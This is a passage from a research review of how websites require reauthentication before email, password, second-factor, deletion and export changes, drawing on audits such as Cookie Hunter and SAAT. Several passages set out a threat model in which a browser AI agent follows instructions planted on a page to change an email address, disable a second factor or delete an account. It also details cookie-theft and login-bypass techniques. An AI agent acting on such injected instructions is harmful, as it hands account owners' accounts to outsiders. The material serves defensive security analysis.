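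No later audit seems to have counted how many sites require a password before an email change. The closest, *Pre-hijacked accounts* (2022), examines a different weakness in email changes. The attacker opens an account with the victim's email address before the victim has ever visited the site. The attacker then asks to change the address to their own but leaves the confirmation link unopened. Later the victim tries to sign up, learns that an account already exists, resets the password and starts using the account. The attacker then opens the link, which changes the address to the attacker's and lets them reset the password.

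A site can block this attack by cancelling pending changes whenever someone resets the password, or by requiring a login before the confirmation link works. A site that does either could pass the 2022 test and still let anyone with a live session change the account's email address without entering the password.

The measurements of account recovery are much less outdated. Email alone was enough to recover an account on 81% of sites in 2017 and on 90% of a smaller, different group in 2024, so control of the registered address remains about as useful to an intruder as it was when Ghasemisharif and colleagues ran their tests. Nobody seems to have measured since then how many sites protect that address against unauthorized changes.

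## Automated audits and what they can see

The audits of password and email changes covered only 96 and 29 websites because researchers had to work through each site's settings by hand. Since at least 2014, researchers have tried to cover more sites with software that logs in and explores them automatically. The largest of these studies covered about 25,000 domains. Its software could usually detect whether a cookie still logged somebody in, but it did not try to change an email address, add a card or delete an account. The study therefore provides much less evidence about reauthentication than the number of sites suggests.

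### A copied cookie and a settings page

In *Convenience over safety*, a student project at Princeton, Chen (2014) examined 109 of the 200 most visited websites in the Alexa ranking. He opened an account on each site by hand because CAPTCHAs and similar defences made automatic sign-up difficult. He also recorded the address of a page on each site that only a logged-in user could see, usually the page for editing personal details.

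A program then opened that page without logging in, found the login form, ticked any "remember me" box, logged in and opened the page again. It compared the word counts of the two versions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two pages use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. If the similarity was low enough, the program treated the login as successful. It then loaded the saved cookies into a second browser and opened the same page there. If the two browsers received nearly identical pages, Chen counted the attack as successful.

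The automatic login worked on 55 of the 109 sites. On 42 of those 55 (76%), the copied cookies opened the page in another browser profile on the same computer. On 33 (60%), they also opened it from a different computer with a different operating system and internet address. Both counts are minimums because the program copied only cookies that outlast the browser session, so it would fail on any site where it had missed the "remember me" box.

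The nine sites that accepted the cookies on only one computer may have checked the device or address, or the remote browser may have failed. LinkedIn's behaviour was easier to interpret. When the program entered the correct password from the second computer, LinkedIn emailed the user a code and required it to complete the login, but it required no code when the program presented the cookie from that same computer.

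The test doesn't establish Chen's conclusion that at least 42 sites gave "complete control" to anyone with the cookie. If the page is a password-change form that asks for the current password, the owner and the thief receive the same form, so the program records a successful attack even though the thief can't complete the change. The same thing happens if the site shows both browsers an identical password prompt instead of the form. Only submitting the form would have shown whether the site required reauthentication to change the setting.

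### Opening accounts on 25,000 domains

Chen's method still needed a person to create every account. *Shepherd* was designed to scan many sites past the login page, but it also needed existing accounts. In *The Cookie Hunter* (2020), Drakonakis, Ioannidis and Polakis automated sign-up too, which they describe as the hardest part.

Their program looks for forms with a password field. A form with two password fields is probably for signing up, and one with a single password field and a single text field is probably for logging in. The program works out what each field is for from its label, using Google Translate if necessary, and enters invented details. It then looks for signs of success, such as the invented name on the homepage or a welcome email. To confirm the account, it opens every link in that email and, if nothing else works, clicks everything clickable on the page that appears. If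 ordinary sign-up fails, it tries to sign up with a Facebook or Google account.

After logging in, the program checks how well the site protects its cookies. A cookie marked "secure" travels only over encrypted connections, and one marked "httpOnly" is hidden from scripts running in the page. The program removes all the cookies with one of these marks and reloads the site. If the program is still logged in, the remaining cookies are enough to take over the session.

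The program then identifies exactly which cookies keep the user logged in. The average site set 14 cookies, which allows more than 16,000 combinations. The program alternates between removing a few cookies from the full set and adding a few to an empty set, and it skips combinations whose results it can infer from earlier tests. Of the 12,040 vulnerable domains where this step produced a result, 9,912 used a single cookie to keep the user logged in.

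In the last step, the program loads only the exposed cookies into a new browser and follows links that a logged-out visitor doesn't see. It searches the pages, their addresses and the browser's storage for the details it entered at sign-up.

Drakonakis and colleagues ran their automated audit on 1,585,964 domains between May and October 2019. They found login or sign-up pages on about 13% of the domains and opened accounts on roughly 12% of those, or 25,242. About half of the domains they audited (12,484) left login cookies open to at least one kind of theft. An eavesdropper could collect the cookies from 10,921 domains. Scripts could read them on 5,680 domains, including some of the same ones, though an attacker would still have to get a malicious script into the page. On 9,324 domains, somebody with the exposed cookies could read personal data, including a phone number on 1,598 and a postal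 address on 656.

The figures for theft matter little for a browser agent because it already has the user's cookies. The personal data matters more, since the program read it without passing a password prompt.

A program that can open accounts only where sign-up is easy may end up with a sample of sites that have weaker security. The study allows a partial check. Of the 1,000 most popular domains, 698 had accounts. The program signed up unaided at 95 of these, and the researchers signed up by hand at another 206. Eavesdroppers could steal login cookies from 46 of the 95 (48%) and 103 of the 206 (50%), so ease of sign-up made almost no difference to how common that flaw was. It could still make a difference to whether sites require reauthentication. More than half of the 698 sites also remained out of reach of both methods.

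### Thirty sites tested by hand

The most useful evidence about reauthentication in the Cookie Hunter study comes from a small manual check. The researchers took 20 domains from the top 1,000, half chosen at random and half picked by hand, and ten more at random from lower in the ranking. They logged in on one computer, copied the exposed cookies to a second computer on a different network, and tried every account function they could find.

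They report full access on 21 sites, partial access on eight and none on Cloudflare, where the cookies worked only on the original computer. They found no other site that restricted cookies this way in any of their experiments, which makes it more likely that some of Chen's nine remote failures were faults in his software.

"Full access" did not always include the ability to change the password. The researchers could change it without knowing the old one on only five of the 30 sites. These were one of the 20 popular sites and four of the ten others. The groups are too small for a firm conclusion, but the difference suggests that audits of popular sites may make the rest of the web look better protected than it is.

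The researchers list the email address among the things they could view and edit on nine sites, including Wish, Bitly and ScienceDirect. Seven of these sites are not among the five with an unprotected password change. Changing the email address there might still have led to a password reset, although the researchers don't report trying this. They also list deleting the account or profile on five sites and adding a credit card on one.

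These numbers can't be turned into rates, because when an action is missing from a site's entry, the site may have asked for a password or may not have offered the action. The sites had also left login cookies exposed, so their security may be weaker than average in other ways. But the researchers copied only the exposed cookies, so a browser agent with the complete set might be able to do more on some of the eight partial-access sites.

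### SAAT and the sites that accept Facebook logins

Automated audits can avoid sign-up forms by using single sign-on, because one Facebook account can open accounts on thousands of sites. In 2022, Ghasemisharif and colleagues used this method in SAAT, a program that automates parts of their 2018 manual audit. They searched the 100,000 highest-ranked sites in the Majestic list and started a Facebook login on 2,689. The login succeeded on 1,900 (71%), a much higher rate than the Cookie Hunter achieved with sign-up forms. They then discarded sites whose login page was on a different domain, which left 1,622.

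SAAT doesn't test changes to the email address or password, although its subject is account and session management. The researchers modelled how a user registers and logs in, but left out linking accounts or adding a password later. They also treated access as all or nothing. A site may accept the cookie for harmless pages and require a password for sensitive ones, as they acknowledge, but SAAT records only whether the cookie changes what the site sends back.

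SAAT opens the login page with and without the cookies and looks for differences, such as whether the test user's name appears. The researchers chose a name unlike any common name or English word. They compared the sites' behaviour with Facebook's advice to developers and OWASP's recommendations on sessions.

| What a site should do | How SAAT tests it | Sites with a result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
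| Require a fresh Facebook login | Starts a login with a copied Facebook cookie | 1,622 | 24 required it; SAAT could bypass 11 of these |
| End access when the user removes the site at Facebook | Removes the site, then tries its cookies daily | 470 | 8 logged the user out; 318 still accepted the cookies after ten days |
| Stop accepting a login after 60 days | Keeps trying the same cookies | 424 | About 48% accepted them after 40 days, and 179 sites after 70 |
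| Cancel the cookies at logout | Logs out, then loads the old cookies into a new browser | 138 | 40.5% let the old cookies back in |
| Keep one account per email address | Signs up by email, then through Facebook | 34 | 4 failed to merge the accounts |

The 60-day limit is the researchers' own choice, borrowed from the lifetime of Facebook's longer-lived access tokens. OWASP doesn't set a number.

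The 11 sites in the first row put the requirement for a fresh login in a web address that the browser passes to Facebook. SAAT deleted that part of the address, and Facebook accepted the cookie as usual. A browser agent that can edit addresses could do the same. The other 13 sites had turned on the requirement in their Facebook settings, where the browser can't remove it. Among other identity providers, Google also lets the site decide, while Apple always requires the user to authenticate again.

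An action without reauthentication stays available for as long as the session lasts. On nearly half the sites with a result, a user who had logged in once could return 40 days later without logging in again, and so could an agent in the same browser. The logout flaw mainly helps thieves, because logging out normally removes the cookie from the user's own browser, which cuts off an agent there, but a thief's copy of the cookie may still work.

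One of Facebook's guidelines bears directly on account takeover. A site should verify the email address before letting someone who signed up through Facebook add a local password. SAAT doesn't test for this, but the paper describes what can go wrong at connpass, an event site that failed to merge accounts. An attacker with the victim's Facebook session can log in, add their own email address, set a password and disconnect Facebook. The victim then cannot regain access, and the attacker can demand a ransom.

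### How far to trust SAAT's results

The researchers saved screenshots before and after each action that could log the user in or out, and compared them by eye with what SAAT had recorded. In the test of removing a site at Facebook, 3% of SAAT's login detections were wrong. The figures in the table are therefore probably accurate for the sites they cover.

Coverage is the larger problem. The researchers tuned SAAT to avoid false detections, even if that meant missing real ones. Of the 1,107 sites it processed in that same test, it found a difference between logged-in and logged-out pages on only 470 (42%). SAAT works more easily on sites that greet users by name on every page, and nobody knows whether those sites manage sessions as well as others do.

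The researchers also repeated the merging and removal tests by hand with Google and Apple logins, making 100 comparisons across 91 sites. Only one result differed from Facebook's. This is good evidence that the flaws are in the sites, not in Facebook's system, but it doesn't cover the sites that SAAT couldn't read.

Any such list of sites also goes out of date quickly. Within 50 days, 119 sites had dropped Facebook login, and 17.6% of the sites offering it returned an error when SAAT tried to use it.

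### Why software stops short of deletion and payment

An automated audit has to find a control before it can test it. This is harder on settings pages than on login forms, because settings pages vary more from site to site. SAAT completed the logout on only 138 of 382 sites (36%), even though the logout control is usually a single button near the top of the page. An option to delete the account is usually harder to find than that button.

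The program must then determine whether the action succeeded. After a login, it can look for the user's name. After a deletion, it can check that the login no longer works, but a login also fails if the site has suspended the account for suspicious behaviour. A change of email address may remain pending until someone opens a confirmation link.

Actions such as deletion and payment are also harder to test repeatedly, and mistakes can do more harm. A program can load a profile page hundreds of times with one account, but it needs a new account for every completed deletion, and the Cookie Hunter could open one on only about an eighth of the sites it tried. Payment tests need a card that the site will accept, and Drakonakis and colleagues could not supply real cards or phone numbers for a study of that size. Clicking everything on a page is tolerable when confirming a test account, but on a checkout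 page it could place an order.

Software that fills in forms can also fail to report reauthentication prompts. It has the test account's password and enters it wherever it finds a password field. Unless its designers make it record each prompt, it could get past one and report only that the action went through, and the site would appear not to require reauthentication.

SAAT opens accounts through Facebook, and these accounts often have no local password. Even if SAAT were extended to change account settings, it would often be unable to test the most common reauthentication check, a password prompt.

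A language model that can read an unfamiliar settings page might overcome the first obstacle, finding the control. It would still need a supply of accounts, and auditors would have to keep it from using the password until it had recorded the prompt. Krause and colleagues still tested every site by hand.

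## Changing or removing a second factor: 85 sites

Second-factor settings are hard to test automatically because the tester needs a phone or a security key as well as an account. In the most detailed study of these settings, two researchers tested 85 popular sites by hand in 2021. A little over half of the sites made users prove their identity before they could change the settings, and about half required this before users could turn the second factor off.

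### Why this setting needs a gate of its own

Many other checks depend on this setting. Suppose a site asks for a one-time code before it deletes an account. If anyone with access to the session can turn off the second factor, the site can no longer ask for that code. It must either ask for the password, as GLPI does for accounts without a second factor, or allow the deletion without a check. Turning off the second factor also weakens logins, because someone who has changed the email address and reset the password can then log in from another computer without a code.

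An intruder can also do damage by adding a second factor. If the account has none, the intruder can register their own phone, and the owner can no longer log in even with the right password. If the account already has one and the site allows several, the intruder can add their own device and use it to answer later prompts. The owner's codes keep working, so the owner has little reason to check the settings.

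A browser agent that follows instructions planted on a page might need only a few more clicks to turn off the second factor than to change the email address. If it did both, an outsider could take over an account that the owner believes is protected by a phone.

### Recording 85 sites

Ghorbani Lyastani, Backes and Bugiel presented *A Systematic Study of the Consistency of Two-Factor Authentication User Journeys* at NDSS, a security conference, in 2023. The study compared how sites let users find, set up, use and turn off a second factor. The researchers wanted to know whether sites handle these steps alike, because people expect a new site to work like the ones they already know. They did not aim to rate the sites' security.

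The researchers started from 2fa.directory, a volunteer-run list of sites that support a second factor, and took the most popular sites in each category, 120 in all. They dropped 35 because of language barriers, regional blocks or costs, which left 85 sites in 26 categories. They had already excluded almost all banks and government sites, where they could not open accounts. Because every site in the sample supported a second factor, these companies probably take account security more seriously than most.

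Between June and August 2021, the two researchers independently recorded their screens as they opened accounts, set up the second factors on offer, logged in again and turned the second factors off. They used the same kind of computer, the same browser and the same network throughout to limit the effect of risk-based checks. From the recordings, they listed 22 features on which sites could differ, such as whether a site explains what a second factor is. Fourteen apply to every site, and the other eight apply only to sites that have some other feature.

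The 22 features include an identity check before the user can change the second-factor settings and another before the user can turn a factor off. For the extended version of the paper, Ghorbani Lyastani and colleagues asked four other researchers to help sort the features by whether they affect security, user experience, both or neither. These two checks were the only features classified as affecting security alone.

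### How many sites had the checks

| What the site required | Sites to which it applies | Sites that required it | Gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity before a change to second-factor settings | 85 | 47 or 48 (55% or 56%) | Yes |
| Proof of identity before turning a factor off | 80 | About half | Yes |
| Confirmation that a new factor works | 85 | More than four-fifths | No |

Ghorbani Lyastani and colleagues describe the first row's result as "most websites". The more exact figure is calculated from their measure of inconsistency, explained below. The second row covers 80 sites because the other five offered no way to turn the factor off.

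The check in the third row does not stop an intruder, though it can look like protection. A site that shows a new user a QR code usually asks for a code from the phone that scanned it. An intruder can scan the QR code with their own phone and supply that code. The check confirms only that the new device works, just as a link sent to a new email address confirms only that the address works.

The counts are low compared with those for passwords. Krause and colleagues found that 83% of password-change forms asked for the current password. The gap of about 27 points is too large to be due to chance, although the two studies covered different sites and the recordings are more than three years older. If anything, a sample of only sites with a second factor should have done better.

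Part of the gap probably comes from the method. The researchers set up the second factor on new accounts and turned it off after logging in again, so they would have missed checks that appear only when a login is old. The other audit did not have this problem because it looked at current-password fields.

Some developers may also have chosen not to require reauthentication for setup, because turning on a second factor normally makes an account safer and each extra prompt gives people another reason to give up. In a survey by Ghorbani Lyastani and colleagues of 308 people who already used second factors, 60 said that a bad experience had led them to use a site less, abandon it or refuse a second factor. This is a fair argument against requiring reauthentication for setup, although without it an intruder could register their own phone. The argument doesn't apply to removing a second factor,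 yet only about half of the sites required reauthentication for that.

### What the checks asked for

The researchers recorded whether a site verified the user's identity, but not which credential it required. When sorting the features, they assumed sites required whatever the user normally logs in with, such as a password plus any second factor. If a site accepts the password alone, anyone who has the password and a live session can remove the second factor, and so can an agent whose password manager fills in the field. To stop them, the site has to ask for that factor before removing it.

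A strict rule on removing a second factor would lock out people who lost their phones and had not set up a recovery method, or send them to customer support. Three-quarters of the sites offered a recovery method, most often a set of one-time codes to print out, but only six required users to set one up. Apple's iCloud had the strictest arrangement. It required a phone number as the second factor and did not let users turn it off.

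The study has little evidence on changing an existing factor. The researchers did not test what happens when a user replaces the phone number that receives the codes, which has the same effect as removing the factor and adding somebody else's. The 47 or 48 sites may therefore include some that check identity when a user first sets up a factor but not when the user later changes the number.

### Which sites had them

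LinkedIn is the paper's example of a site that verified the user's identity before letting them set up a second factor. By contrast, a group of 30 sites "almost entirely" left out both the identity check and any notice of a change, according to Ghorbani Lyastani and colleagues. Software grouped these sites by the similarity of their features. The group includes Facebook, Instagram, Booking.com and Mailchimp, but the description applies to the group as a whole, so any one of them may be an exception.

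Six of those 30 sites, including GitLab and the password manager 1Password, also belong to a group of sites that almost always verified identity before removing a second factor. These six may well have required verification for removal but not for setup, which would be a reasonable compromise.

Less popular sites were more likely to be in the group of 30. That group contains 6 of the 31 sites from the top 500 (19%), 10 of the 29 ranked between 501 and 4,000 (34%), and 14 of the 25 ranked lower (56%). The link between group and rank is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The groups also depend on all 14 general features, so this is indirect evidence about one check. Similarly, the small manual test in the Cookie Hunter study found that an unprotected password change was more common on sites outside the top 1,000.

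### Measuring inconsistency with entropy

To measure how far sites agree on a feature, the researchers used Shannon entropy. For a feature that a share *p* of sites have and the rest lack, the formula is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The result, in bits, is 0 if every site does the same thing and 1 if the sites split evenly, so it reflects how hard it is to guess what the next site will do. For example, 6 of the 85 sites made a second factor mandatory and 79 did not, so *p* is 6/85, or about 0.07. The first term is 0.27 and the second is 0.10, which add up to 0.37 bits. A visitor who guessed that a second factor was optional would be right about 93% of the time.

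Either 47 or 48 of the 85 sites had an identity check before a settings change. This count is inferred from the published entropy of 0.99 bits, which fits only a split of 47 to 38 or 48 to 37. The entropy is the same whichever group is larger, but "most websites" had the check, so the larger number must be the sites with it. For features whose full counts appear in the paper, calculating the entropy from those counts reproduces the published figure.

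The split is so even that two of the 85 sites picked at random differ half the time on whether they require reauthentication. Knowing that one site protects its second-factor settings therefore barely helps predict whether another does.

Entropy measures agreement, so it would fall to 0 whether all 85 sites adopted the check or all dropped it. It also changes little when sites are split almost evenly. If 12 more sites added the check, the share with it would rise from 56% to 71%, a large improvement for users, but the entropy would fall only from 0.99 to 0.87. The plain count is more useful for judging security. Ghorbani Lyastani and colleagues accept that sites could all follow the same bad design, but they were studying whether sites agree.

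They also counted the features on which each pair of sites differed. The average site differed from the others on 6 to 7 of the 14 general features. If sites had chosen at random among the options for each feature, the average would have been about 8.5, so their choices were closer to random than to uniform. A site typically differed on two or three features even from the site most similar to it.

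### How often there is a second factor to ask for

A site can ask for a second factor only if it supports one and the user has set it up. *Simple But Not Secure* reports the broadest count of support, finding it on 910 of the 10,000 highest-ranked sites in Tranco. The paper combined 2fa.directory, which listed 533 of these sites, with its own search program, which found 798, and 421 sites appeared in both. If the two sources missed sites independently, the true total would be about 1,010, and the combined list would be about 90% complete. But both probably overlook the same obscure sites, so the total may be higher.

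The 910 sites are 9% of the total, but many of the 10,000 domains have no user accounts. Support for a second factor is much more common among sites where people can open an account. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Gavazzi and colleagues that found it on 42.3% of 208 widely used sites.

Few accounts have a second factor, even on sites that offer one. It was optional on 79 of the 85 sites recorded in 2021, and the vast majority of the 85 did not promote it at sign-up or login. A reauthentication check that relied only on a second factor would therefore protect few users, so sites need a password prompt or something similar for everyone else.

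Whether an agent can pass the prompt also depends on the kind of second factor. Of the 910 sites, 650 supported authenticator apps, 330 supported text messages and 197 supported email. An agent in a browser normally can't read the codes that an authenticator app generates on the user's phone, unless the user keeps those codes in a password manager on the computer. At 58 of the 910, email was the only second factor, so an agent with access to the mailbox could pass the prompt as easily as the user.

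If a user has registered several factors, an agent or intruder can look for the easiest one. In the 2021 study, half of the sites that offered more than one kind of factor required users to set up a particular kind first. At some, for example, users had to register a phone number before they could add a security key. The phone number may then remain as an alternative, in which case the account is only as well protected as that number.

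Account recovery can sometimes bypass a second factor without anyone changing the setting. Wang and colleagues report that Amft and colleagues simulated losing the second factor on 71 test accounts and then tried to regain access. On 52.1% of the accounts, access to the registered email address was enough. At those sites, requiring reauthentication to remove a second factor stops someone who has only the session, but an agent that can read the mailbox could use account recovery instead.

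No later audit seems to have repeated the 2021 count of reauthentication checks on these settings. Wang and colleagues examined how people log in and reset passwords, and deliberately left out what someone can do with a session already open.

### Remembered devices

Entering a code at every login is tiresome, so many sites offer to remember a device with a "trusted device" cookie, as described earlier. They then skip the second factor at later logins from that browser, usually for a set period.

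The figures from 2021 imply that 38 of the 85 sites (45%) could remember a device. On 23 of them the user had to choose this, 8 (including Google) did it unless the user opted out, and 7 (including 1Password) did it without asking. *Simple But Not Secure*, the later study, lists 180 sites that could remember a device, which is 44% of the 407 where its researchers could open an account and turn on a second factor.

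The researchers then tested whether the cookie worked on a different computer with a different browser and internet address. It worked on 93 of the 180 sites, so a thief with both the password and the cookie would not have needed the second factor on those sites. The other 87 also relied on something else, such as the internet address or the browser's fingerprint, a set of technical details that helps to identify the browser.

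The difference between the 93 sites and the 87 matters to a thief but not to an agent, because an agent works in the remembered browser itself and so could skip the second factor at all 180. If the password manager also fills in the password, the agent can log in to a site where the user is logged out, without anyone touching a phone. A second factor at login therefore doesn't reliably limit an agent to the accounts that are already open.

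Neither study tested whether a remembered device also skips the second factor when the user tries to change a setting. The cookie on a remembered device is reasonable evidence that a login comes from the user's usual browser, but it doesn't show who is using that browser, which the site needs to check before letting someone remove a second factor. A site that reuses its login routine for settings changes could let the agent remove the second factor without being asked for it.

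Frequent prompts at login can also lead people to stay logged in for longer. When Ghorbani Lyastani and colleagues asked survey participants how they had reacted to differences between sites, about 6% of the answers described ways to avoid the second factor. One participant stayed logged in to the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to avoid repeating it. The second factor helps protect that account against a stranger with a stolen password, but anyone who gets hold of the browser, or any agent working in it, will find the session still open.

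## Deleting an account and exporting its data

Deletion destroys an account, and an export can give an intruder a copy of its data that the owner can't get back. Intruders who change the email address or second factor, by contrast, usually want to keep using the account. Most research on deletion and export comes from privacy researchers, because laws in Europe, California and China give users rights over the data that companies hold about them. These researchers studied whether users could find the deletion option and complete the process, but few counted how often sites verified the requester's identity.

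### What the deletion studies counted

*An Empirical Analysis of Data Deletion and Opt-Out Choices on 150 Websites* (Habib, Zou and colleagues, 2019) covered the widest range of sites. Between April and October 2018, the researchers examined 50 sites from each of three popularity bands in Alexa's top 10,000 and opened accounts where they could. They found a way to delete data on 111 of the 150 sites (74%).

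Of the 111 sites that offered deletion, 75 mentioned it only in the privacy policy, and 81 policies told users to send an email. At most 36 of the 150 sites (24%) had a deletion option in the account settings, where a password prompt would normally appear.

Habib and colleagues measured effort by counting the clicks, check boxes, form fields and similar actions on the shortest route from the home page. Deletion took 5.3 actions on average. A password prompt would have counted as one form field, the same as a box for the user's name. The researchers stopped counting just before the button that submits the request, so they would have missed any prompt that appeared after it. Their recording form has no question about passwords or codes, so the study can't show how many sites required reauthentication.

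It also does not show what a company's staff would ask for before acting on an emailed request. Some probably want proof of identity, while others may accept any message from the registered address. An agent that can use the user's webmail could send such a message even if the user were logged out of the site.

*Understanding Account Deletion and Relevant Dark Patterns on Social Media* (Schaffner, Lingareddy and Chetty, 2022) covers the 20 largest social media platforms in the United States and draws on 490 screens from their deletion processes. Dark patterns are interface designs that steer people towards what suits the company. The researchers recommended clearer terms and the option to delete an account from any device. The screens probably also show where platforms asked for a password, so someone could review them for evidence of reauthentication.

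Kelly and Rubin (2022), in *Dark Pattern Typology*, recorded attempts to delete or deactivate accounts on 26 social networking sites and found at least one dark pattern on each. A later version of the study covers 25 sites. According to The Conversation's *Struggling to cancel an online service?*, nine of those 25 made users do unnecessary work, such as talking to a company representative or answering an email to confirm the decision. But a thief who has only the session cookie can't answer an email sent to the owner, so the extra step may have protected accounts from unauthorized deletion on some of the nine sites.

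### A count from mobile apps

*How Are Your Zombie Accounts?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest count of identity checks before deletion, though it covers phone apps, not websites. The team, which is not the one that studied single sign-on, took 30 apps from Chinese app stores and 30 from Google Play's list of top free apps in the United States, based on October 2021 rankings. Using a new phone, phone number and email address, they opened an account on each app, used it for at least half an hour and then tried to delete it.

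On 52 of the 60 apps, users could delete their account without contacting the company. Of those, 22 (42%) had an authentication step, 34 showed a notice about the deletion, and 16 asked for a reason.

If the 52 apps were a random sample of similar apps, the 95% interval for the share with an authentication step would be about 30% to 56%. The whole range is far below the 83% of password-change forms that asked for the current password, but the comparison is loose because many app accounts probably use a phone number instead of a password. The testers had also logged in recently, so the 42% may leave out checks that appear only when the last login was long ago, and it is probably too low for ordinary users.

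The figure also covers all kinds of authentication, including weak ones. Liu and colleagues asked 20 people to delete test accounts on three apps each and then interviewed them. Eighteen had met an authentication step, and 14 of those approved of it, although five of the 14 said it should be no harder than receiving a code by text or email. One of the four who objected pointed out that a thief with the phone would also receive the code. This is a good objection, because a code sent to the device that holds the session proves very little. A code sent to a phone would still stop an agent working on the user's laptop, unless the laptop also displays the user's text messages.

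The most recent study, *Available but Not Usable* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined the settings of large social media apps in November 2025, using test accounts with birth dates that made the users under 18. TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat all required verification before deletion and then imposed a 30-day wait. Three platforms are too few to estimate how common this is, and they may treat teenagers' accounts differently from adults'. Smaller sites may well be less strict. The Cookie Hunter study manually checked 30 sites in 2019 and found that stolen cookies were enough to delete the account or profile on five.

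### Waiting periods

When someone asks to delete an account, many services first deactivate it, then erase it only if the owner doesn't come back within a set number of days. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Twitter all refused to delete accounts immediately and announced grace periods of up to 30 days, according to *About Engaging and Governing Strategies* (2023).

A password prompt is meant to stop a deletion request that the account's owner didn't intend. A waiting period gives the owner time to cancel the request after it is submitted, which can limit the damage even on a site that never requires a password. For example, if a user tells a browser agent to delete some old posts and it deletes the whole account, the user can log in within the next few weeks and cancel the deletion.

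A waiting period works only if the owner notices the deletion request in time and can still log in. An intruder who changes the email address and password before asking for deletion leaves the owner with no way to cancel, and the 30 days may run out while the owner argues with customer support. Markert and colleagues found no clear steps on most sites for restoring a hacked or deleted account, and say that an owner could restore one only with access to the email account. Someone who visits a photo archive twice a year may also miss the whole period. A waiting period is therefore a good remedy for an agent's mistake on an account in regular use, but a poor one for a deliberate takeover.

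Of the 52 apps on which Liu and colleagues could delete accounts, 22 told users how long deletion would take. The stated times ranged from immediately to a year and averaged 14.75 days. A delay protects the account's owner only if they can cancel the deletion, and only a few apps allowed that. Thirty of the 52 had no authentication step, and going by what the apps told users, most of those 30 must also have offered no way to cancel.

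Some privacy researchers criticize sites for having waiting periods before deletion. *About Engaging and Governing Strategies* lists the grace period among unnecessary obstacles, and Kelly and Rubin class an easy way to reverse the decision as a dark pattern because it encourages people to return. The worst four of the 25 sites in their later sample let users reactivate an account indefinitely, so users could never permanently delete the account and its data. If logging in is enough to reactivate an account, an agent that opens the site and uses a saved password could also undo a deletion the user wanted.

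The length of the wait before deletion also matters. In a survey of 647 people in the United States and China, Liu and colleagues found that 90% wanted a company to delete their data within seven days, including 44% who wanted it deleted immediately. Of the 363 who did not ask for immediate deletion, 174 wanted to be able to change their minds. A week's wait would be too long for at least the 44%, but it would let a regular user reverse an agent's mistake. A 30-day wait protects more owners, but it delays deletion longer for everyone who meant to leave.

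### Easy exit against protection

Campaigners for easier deletion have good evidence that companies use extra steps to keep customers. In the same survey, 100 people said they had tried and failed to delete an account. Sixty-two couldn't find the option and 58 blamed the number of steps, while only four had changed their minds. The Conversation also quotes an estimate that at least 35.5% of attempts to delete a social media account did not end in deletion.

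Regulators have made the same complaint about subscriptions. The US Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of deliberately making Prime hard to cancel, through a process Amazon code-named "Iliad". *Staying at the Roach Motel* (2023) describes a cancellation at Bloomberg that took ten clicks and a conversation with a chatbot. The Daily Wire made users complete a three-question survey and type "CONFIRM".

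Every step that a site removes for the user's convenience also helps somebody who steals a session, or an agent that follows instructions planted on a page. Deletion can destroy years of messages and photographs in a few seconds, which is a good reason for GitHub to require reauthentication for it.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because the steps that annoy users most do nothing for security.

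| Step before or after deletion | Does it stop someone with only a stolen cookie? | Does it stop an agent in the user's browser? |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, special offer or typed phrase | No | No |
| "Are you sure?" screen | No | No, though it may prevent a slip |
| Link or code sent to the registered email address | Yes | Not if it can open the mailbox |
| Current password | Yes | Yes, unless a password manager fills it in |
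| Waiting period | No, but the owner may be able to cancel | No, but the owner may be able to cancel |

A site could remove everything in the first row without helping a thief. An agent will complete a survey that makes a human user give up. By contrast, an owner who knows the password can enter it in a few seconds.

Some critics accept a password check before deletion. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers who studied 25 sites recommend a two-step process in which the user clicks an easily found button, then either passes a neutral confirmation screen or enters the password. The two options are similar in usability, but only the password reauthenticates the user.

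Friction can also help users without checking their identity. Maastricht University's *The Instagram zombie accounts* (2023) discusses how Instagram displays deactivation more prominently than deletion and asks users for a reason. It suggests that these features could be seen as "desirable friction" that gives users a chance to reflect, though other researchers call them dark patterns. Such a pause may help somebody who is deleting an account in anger, but it won't stop an intruder who has already decided to delete it.

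The harder disagreement is over account owners who can't reauthenticate. Someone who hasn't used an account for ten years is especially likely to have forgotten the password, but also has a good security reason to delete the account. Liu and colleagues point to breaches at Myspace and Google+ that affected tens of millions of users, some of whom may not have visited in years. If a strict password prompt makes such people give up, their data stays exposed to future breaches. People who signed up through Facebook may have no password for the site.

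A site can instead let these users prove their identity with an emailed code, and add a short waiting period in case an agent reads the code from the mailbox. This seems a better compromise than not requiring reauthentication, because it delays the owner of a forgotten account by a week at most and gives the owner of an active account two chances to stop the deletion.

Reauthentication before account deletion probably matters more now than in 2018, when most of the sites that Habib and colleagues examined had no deletion button in the settings. Apple's App Store has since begun to require apps that let users create accounts to let them delete accounts too. A deletion button helps people leave, but unless the developer also adds a reauthentication check, anyone with a live session can delete the account.

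### Exporting data: the download button and the formal request

Even a site that can reverse a deletion has reason to require reauthentication for export. An export leaves the account unchanged, so the owner may never notice it, and a waiting period can't retrieve a file that an intruder has already downloaded. Yet the OWASP and GitHub lists of protected actions described earlier don't include export.

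Users can get a copy of their data in two ways, and research on one is little guide to the other. Many services have a download button inside the account. Anyone who can open the account can use the button unless the site requires reauthentication first. Data protection law also lets people send a formal access request to any organisation that holds data about them, even if they have never had an account there. The organisation must work out from an email or a form whether the sender is the person named in it. It may send somebody's records to an impostor if it asks for too little proof, but asking for a copy of a passport may put off genuine applicants and leave it holding more of their data.

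*Let My Data Go* (2026) examined formal requests made under Californian law to data brokers, which are businesses that collect and sell personal information. The researchers acted on behalf of two fictitious people, asking each broker to delete the person's data and, in a separate request, to stop selling it. People normally have no account with a data broker, so the broker cannot use a logged-in session or a password to check who is making the request.

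Other work on formal requests measures whether companies comply. Liu and colleagues cite research in Germany by Herrmann and colleagues, in which apps and websites dealt satisfactorily with only 52% to 57% of requests to delete an account. These rates don't measure whether a company would send data to the wrong person.

Even a perfect count of identity checks on formal requests would not show how companies protect the download button. A company might demand an identity document from somebody who writes in but give the same file to anybody who clicks the button in an open session. Another might ask for a password before the download but check emailed requests carelessly. The two routes also fail for different reasons, because formal requests depend on the judgement of staff, while the button depends on code that a developer wrote once for every user.

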